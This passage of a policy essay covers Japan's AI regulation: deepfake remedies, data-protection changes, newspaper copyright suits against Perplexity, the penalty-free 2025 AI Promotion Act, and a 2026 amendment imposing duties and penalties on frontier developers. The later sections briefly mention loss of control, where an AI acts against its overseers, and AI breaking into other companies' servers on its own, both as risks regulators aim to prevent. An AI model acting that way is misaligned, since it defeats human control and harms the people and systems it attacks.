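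Chambers describes several partial protections. Celebrities can sue under the right of publicity, but only if the use is aimed solely at exploiting their power to attract customers. Anyone can object to unauthorised use of their likeness, but damages are in principle limited to compensation for mental distress. Unfair competition law may apply if the public would be confused, though confusion is less likely when a video carries an AI label.

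The Tentative Summary discussed deepfakes as a danger to elections and public order but did not mention sexual deepfakes, whose victims are often private individuals. Such a victim could rely on the right to one's likeness, and perhaps on defamation law, but would first have to find out who made the image. Japanese law allows victims to ask a social media company to identify the person who posted unlawful material. This can work if the company has that information, but the image may have spread widely by then.

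The council's members wrote that AI had "democratised" the ability to run disinformation campaigns, and pointed to a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that had moved share prices. But the Penal Code offences they relied on (defamation, damage to credit and obstruction of business) all protect somebody's reputation or business. A fabricated event that misleads voters without defaming anyone or disrupting a business might not be covered.

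In its June 2026 draft revision of the AI Basic Plan, the government took up the council's idea of supporting tools that detect AI-generated content, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Detection can help platforms and newsrooms stop a false image from spreading, but it gives the person in the image no new rights.

### Personal data and schools

The council's members thought chatbots could learn more about people than search engines do, because users explain what they want in full sentences. A provider might store the conversations and use them to target advertising without the user realising. Even a model trained only on public web pages could collect facts about one person and produce an improper profile. As a remedy, the council proposed disclosure by companies. Italy's privacy regulator had gone much further in March 2023, when it ordered a temporary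 halt to ChatGPT in the country, though the deputy prime minister called that excessive.

Parliament has since made it easier to use personal data for AI. Under the rules now in force, if several companies send personal data to a developer that matches the records to train a model, the developer needs every individual's consent. An amendment passed in July 2026 removes that requirement, subject to conditions, when the data is used only to produce statistics or for AI development that counts as statistical processing. It takes effect within two years of promulgation. The argument for the change is that a model may need only patterns across many people, not facts about any one of them. People who worry about profiling will have to trust developers to use the data only as permitted, and the council itself had doubted that anyone could easily check this.

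Guidelines suit schools better than they suit creators, because a teacher can see a pupil's work and set the rules for the next assignment, while an illustrator has no such authority over an AI company. The education ministry aimed to finish its guidelines for schools before the summer of 2023. The council's members worried that AI would make pupils less creative, but they also expected it to help teachers adapt lessons and prepare tests.

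### Whether existing law works in practice

The most important test is under way in the Tokyo District Court. The Yomiuri newspaper sued Perplexity, an American AI search company, on 7 August 2025. It is seeking an injunction and about 2.1 billion yen, and Perplexity disputes the claims, according to the OECD's *Perplexity AI Faces Lawsuit in Japan Over Copyright Infringement* (2026). The Asahi and the Nikkei sued on 26 August for 2.2 billion yen each, which Bloomberg Law's *Top Japan News Outlets Sue Perplexity for Copyright Breach* (2025) put at $15 million. They allege that Perplexity copied and stored their articles, ignored robots.txt and attributed inaccurate summaries to them, according to Hogan Lovells' *Asahi Shimbun Co. v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

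These cases may show how far Article 30-4 protects a service that looks up articles and summarises them for its users. Ignoring robots.txt does not by itself make copying illegal. Under the 2024 interpretation, doing so may matter if the publisher sells, or evidently plans to sell, a database for data analysis and the AI company evades the block to copy that database. Even then, the infringement would concern the database, not the individual articles. Article 47-5 separately allows services to show small portions of a work alongside their results, so the court may also have to decide how large a portion is allowed.

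The publishers may also have a claim outside copyright law. In 2005 the Intellectual Property High Court ruled on a company that had copied and distributed the Yomiuri newspaper's online headlines. The court found that copyright did not protect the headlines, but it awarded damages because the company had repeatedly taken the product of the newspaper's work for commercial gain. It refused to grant an injunction to stop the copying.

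Supporters of the council's approach can reasonably say that the courts should have a chance to apply the law before parliament changes it. Some AI companies also argue that existing procedures for obtaining evidence are adequate. At the April hearing, Okada asked the newspaper association whether its members' lawsuits had shown otherwise. He added that if court procedures were too weak, it was unclear how much a voluntary code could achieve.

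But a victory for three national newspapers would not show that an illustrator could also win. Japan has no American-style disclosure of evidence before trial and no punitive or statutory damages. A successful claimant generally recovers lost profits or a reasonable licence fee, which for a few drawings could be less than the cost of suing. The government's June 2026 intellectual property plan includes work on stronger civil remedies and on collective enforcement by rights holders, according to *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026). Collective enforcement would address the illustrator's costs more directly than the code does, but would still leave imitation of style outside copyright.

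## The case for binding rules on the most capable AI

People who want binding rules on the most capable systems, often called frontier AI, want the government to learn of dangers early and to be able to order companies to act, because some harms are hard to remedy afterward. A court can award a newspaper compensation if an AI company copies its articles, but it can do far less after someone has used AI to shut down a hospital network or make a biological weapon.

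The law Parliament passed in 2025 relies on companies to cooperate. By November 2026 the government was preparing an amendment that would let it compel a small group of them to do so.

### The 2024 proposal and the turn to legislation

The idea of a frontier law came from advisers to the ruling party, the LDP. In February 2024, five members of a working group under the LDP AI Project Team, the team of legislators that wrote the party's AI white papers, drafted *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. Tonomura, Okada, Ikegai and colleagues (2024) reasoned that existing laws already covered much of what people do with AI. The G7's Hiroshima guidelines covered developers and providers, but each country had to decide how to make companies follow them.

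One proposal was for the government to designate the developers of the largest models. Those developers would have to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models from theft and report regularly on their compliance. Developers that failed to do so would face penalties.

The party saw this as compatible with promoting AI. In the subtitle of its April 2024 white paper, 自民党's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), it promised to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country, and the paper had a chapter each on competitiveness and safety.

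Council member Atsushi Okada co-wrote the draft. The council began discussing legislation in May 2024, and its AI Policy Study Group started work on 2 August, according to a timeline in Fukuoka's *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a law firm newsletter.

### Catastrophic risk, AISI and the safety summits

The council had said little about catastrophic risks. The seven risks in the Tentative Summary did not include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. The summary left it to the police and courts to deal with weapons.

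Japan took on the subject mainly through international meetings. In November 2023 it joined 27 other countries and the EU in signing the declaration of Britain's Bletchley Park summit, which recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Kishida announced AISI the next month, and it opened in February 2024. In September 2024 the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (adversarial testing).

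At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Japan and other governments agreed to have their safety institutes work together. Sixteen AI companies, none of them Japanese, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused less on catastrophic risks. Japan signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

These meetings gave Japan expertise and foreign contacts, but no new authority over companies. AISI can test a model if the developer gives it access, but it has no power to demand that access. Strengthening the institute was one of six themes in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), an April paper on revising the AI Basic Plan.

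### Why the 2025 law has no penalties

The study group and the council finished their interim report on 4 February 2025, after the group had met seven times and heard from fifteen researchers, companies and others. They wanted to both encourage innovation and deal with risks by combining existing laws with guidelines based on international principles. They would reserve new legal duties for cases where voluntary efforts could not be expected to work.

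They recommended a central headquarters, a national plan, and government inquiries followed by guidance and advice. For AI in essential services, they relied on each industry's existing laws. According to the official summary of the report, *中間とりまとめ 概要* (2025), they also wanted the government to keep studying the legal system after these steps, to prepare for future risks.

Officials had already decided against stronger powers. On 20 January, Jiji Press reported that the bill would contain no penalties or improvement orders, but that the government planned to have the option of naming businesses in malicious cases, such as AI used for fraud or cyberattacks. Article 16 of the Act, as passed, allows the government to provide information but does not mention naming companies.

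The Cabinet Office used two sets of figures to support the AI bill in its overview, *AI法案 概要* (2025). Japan's private investment in AI was about $0.7 billion in 2023, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. But in a KPMG survey, 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China, and only 13 percent thought current rules made AI safe to use.

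The investment figures are a reason to avoid burdening developers. The survey is harder to reconcile with a law that has no penalties. However, it asked about regulation in general, and many respondents were probably thinking of privacy or fraud rather than biological weapons.

### How the AI Promotion Act works

The Act has 28 articles, most of them about what the government must do. It sets up the AI Strategy Headquarters and the AI Basic Plan, and Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines on the proper development and use of AI. The headquarters adopted these guidelines on 19 December 2025.

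One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) points out that, in substance, only Article 7 is addressed to companies. That article requires businesses that use AI in their products or work to cooperate with national and local government policies.

Article 16 contains the government's main power over risk. It works in three steps:

1. Officials collect information on how people are developing and using AI.
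2. They analyse cases in which someone has violated people's rights or interests by using AI for an improper purpose or in an inappropriate way.
3. They give businesses guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures".

This works for a case like a fraudulent chatbot, where there is a victim and a company that wants to protect its reputation, but less well for frontier risk. The article refers to violations that have already happened, so it is doubtful whether officials can use it to demand a report about a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

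A review clause in the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to examine how the Act is working, in light of international and social developments, and to take any necessary measures. Lawyers at White & Case, in *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (2026), saw the Act as a continuation of Japan's soft-law policy, not a major change.

In its June 2026 draft revision of the AI Basic Plan, the government addressed the growing risk of cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind, Jiji Press reported. In the final version, which the cabinet approved on 14 July, the government promised to review the legal system, including the Act, actively and constantly.

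### The European and Californian alternatives

The EU has gone much further. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model and summarise its training data. Providers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations), though the provider can contest the presumption. California has a higher threshold and smaller penalties.

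| | Japan's 2025 Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California's frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | 10²⁵ operations (presumption) | 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Cooperate with government policy | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million |

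The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The EU reserves its largest fines, 7 percent of turnover or €35 million, for banned uses of AI rather than breaches of the rules for these models.

Counting operations lets a developer tell in advance whether the law applies. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. At the first meeting of the Japanese working group on the amendment, one member said the law would also need categories based on what a model can do.

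### Companies that did not cooperate

The best evidence for binding rules in Japan is that the voluntary system has failed at least once. In an outline of 18 November 2026, the working group recorded that some businesses had not cooperated with government inquiries under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the fullest account, notes that the outline does not identify the businesses or the inquiries.

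Nothing in the outline connects X with the failed inquiries. X is an obvious candidate because in January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked it to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing sexualised images of real people, but that public dispute does not establish that X refused a request under Article 16.

It is hard to say how serious the problem is without knowing how many companies refused or what officials had asked them. The officials who reported it were also proposing stronger government powers. Still, a single refusal matters more for frontier AI than for most products, because only a few companies make the most capable models and officials cannot get the same information elsewhere. Ichikawa's argument that soft law works in Japan depended on companies valuing their relations with the government, and a foreign developer with few staff in Tokyo has less reason to value them.

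### The first drafts of an amendment

The working group, chaired by Joji Shishido, first met on 28 October 2026. Three of its members, Okada, Tonomura and Ikegai, had written the 2024 proposal. Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office and formerly a leading member of the LDP AI Project Team, told them that simply debating whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. The party had used similar language in May, when 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) called for a shift from the strength of regulation to "designing trust".

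Members thought Article 16 worked in some areas and not in others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). One suggested it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another said industry laws regulate the use of AI but leave a gap while a company is developing or experimenting with a model. Members also raised the possibility of emergency orders and of direct penalties where public safety was at stake.

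Others were more cautious and did not want the AI law to take over problems that privacy or industry laws could handle. They warned that companies unsure whether the rules applied to them would hold back. They also worried that if Japan could not enforce the law abroad, domestic companies would bear most of the burden.

On 11 November officials proposed limiting new legislation to specified risks from AI systems above a certain level of capability. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else, so a weak chatbot that gave bad advice and a powerful one that produced a defamatory article would both fall outside the amendment.

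Companies above the threshold would have to take safety measures and report to the government. The government could recommend improvements and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo report, says that the government wanted a way to deal with malicious companies that refuse to talk after something goes wrong, and that it planned to publish its overall reform by the end of the year.

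### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 11 November. The Cabinet Office withheld Sakana AI's and OpenAI's papers.

Anthropic called developers' voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear, binding duties, with government supervision, for developers of the most advanced models only. Those duties could include reporting serious incidents and publishing a risk report every six months. Anthropic also asked that a single evaluation and report be valid in several countries, and that reports under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards the legal duty.

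Anthropic's support for binding rules on itself is notable, but the company would lose little under this plan. It already has to meet similar requirements in Europe and California, and a Japanese law that accepted the same reports would add few costs.

Google advised against a rigid approach and against any duties on companies before they release a model. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit with existing cybersecurity reporting and to focus on cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. This would prevent a flood of trivial reports, but officials could also miss hearing about near misses, which are often the best warning of a larger accident. Google wanted safety standards to apply to every company, whatever its size or country and whether or not it released its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download.

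SB Intuitions, SoftBank's language model developer, mainly wanted the system to work the same way for services run from abroad, so that companies that took precautions in Japan would not be at a disadvantage. It also asked the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets.

### Penalties for defying the government

The outline of 18 November met many of these requests. It covers providers whose AI could play a central part in a cyberattack or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. Providers of specialised systems with little potential for such harm may be exempt. The outline also covers foreign services that people in Japan use to a certain extent.

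A company that builds another developer's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties. If a Japanese bank ran its customer service on an American model, the American provider would be responsible for stopping the model from helping with a cyberattack. The working group was reluctant to impose the same duty on the bank.

The working group insisted that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change, and that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate. It therefore chose what it called indirect penalties, under which a company would face punishment for failing to report or for disobeying the government, but not simply for having poor safety measures.

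This protects a company that makes an honest mistake with a new technology, and it spares courts from deciding how much testing is enough. It is also the weakest part of the plan for preventing catastrophe. A provider could neglect its safety measures until officials noticed, and the harm might come before they had issued a recommendation, waited for a response and then issued an order. The plan depends on officials finding out early, so the government's new power to demand reports may matter more than the penalties. Unlike Article 16, that power is meant to apply when serious harm is only a possibility. AISI would also have a larger role, which the outline does not define.

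Officials presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. Providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents, and the government could punish those that disobeyed its orders, according to a Jiji report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The safety measures would require companies to make their AI refuse questions about how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and to prevent it from breaking into other companies' servers on its own, according to a Kyodo report that IT之家 summarised two days later. People who only use AI would not face these penalties.

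Refusal is a less precise safeguard against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, because security staff need to ask how attacks work to stop them. The council had also wanted defenders to use AI. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that providers of AI with offensive cyber abilities would also have to verify their users, which could let them help defenders while refusing unverified users.

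The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal gives a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals, but names no source for either figure. Jiji's report contains no amounts or prison terms. If Faisal's figure is correct, the fine would be well below the EU's and too small to deter a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The threat of prison might have more effect, at least on managers who live in Japan.

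The government would find binding rules hardest to enforce against developers with no office in Japan, which could ignore an order. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have more reason to comply because they have businesses in Japan that they would not want to lose. Once a developer has released a model's weights, neither the developer nor the government can recall every copy.
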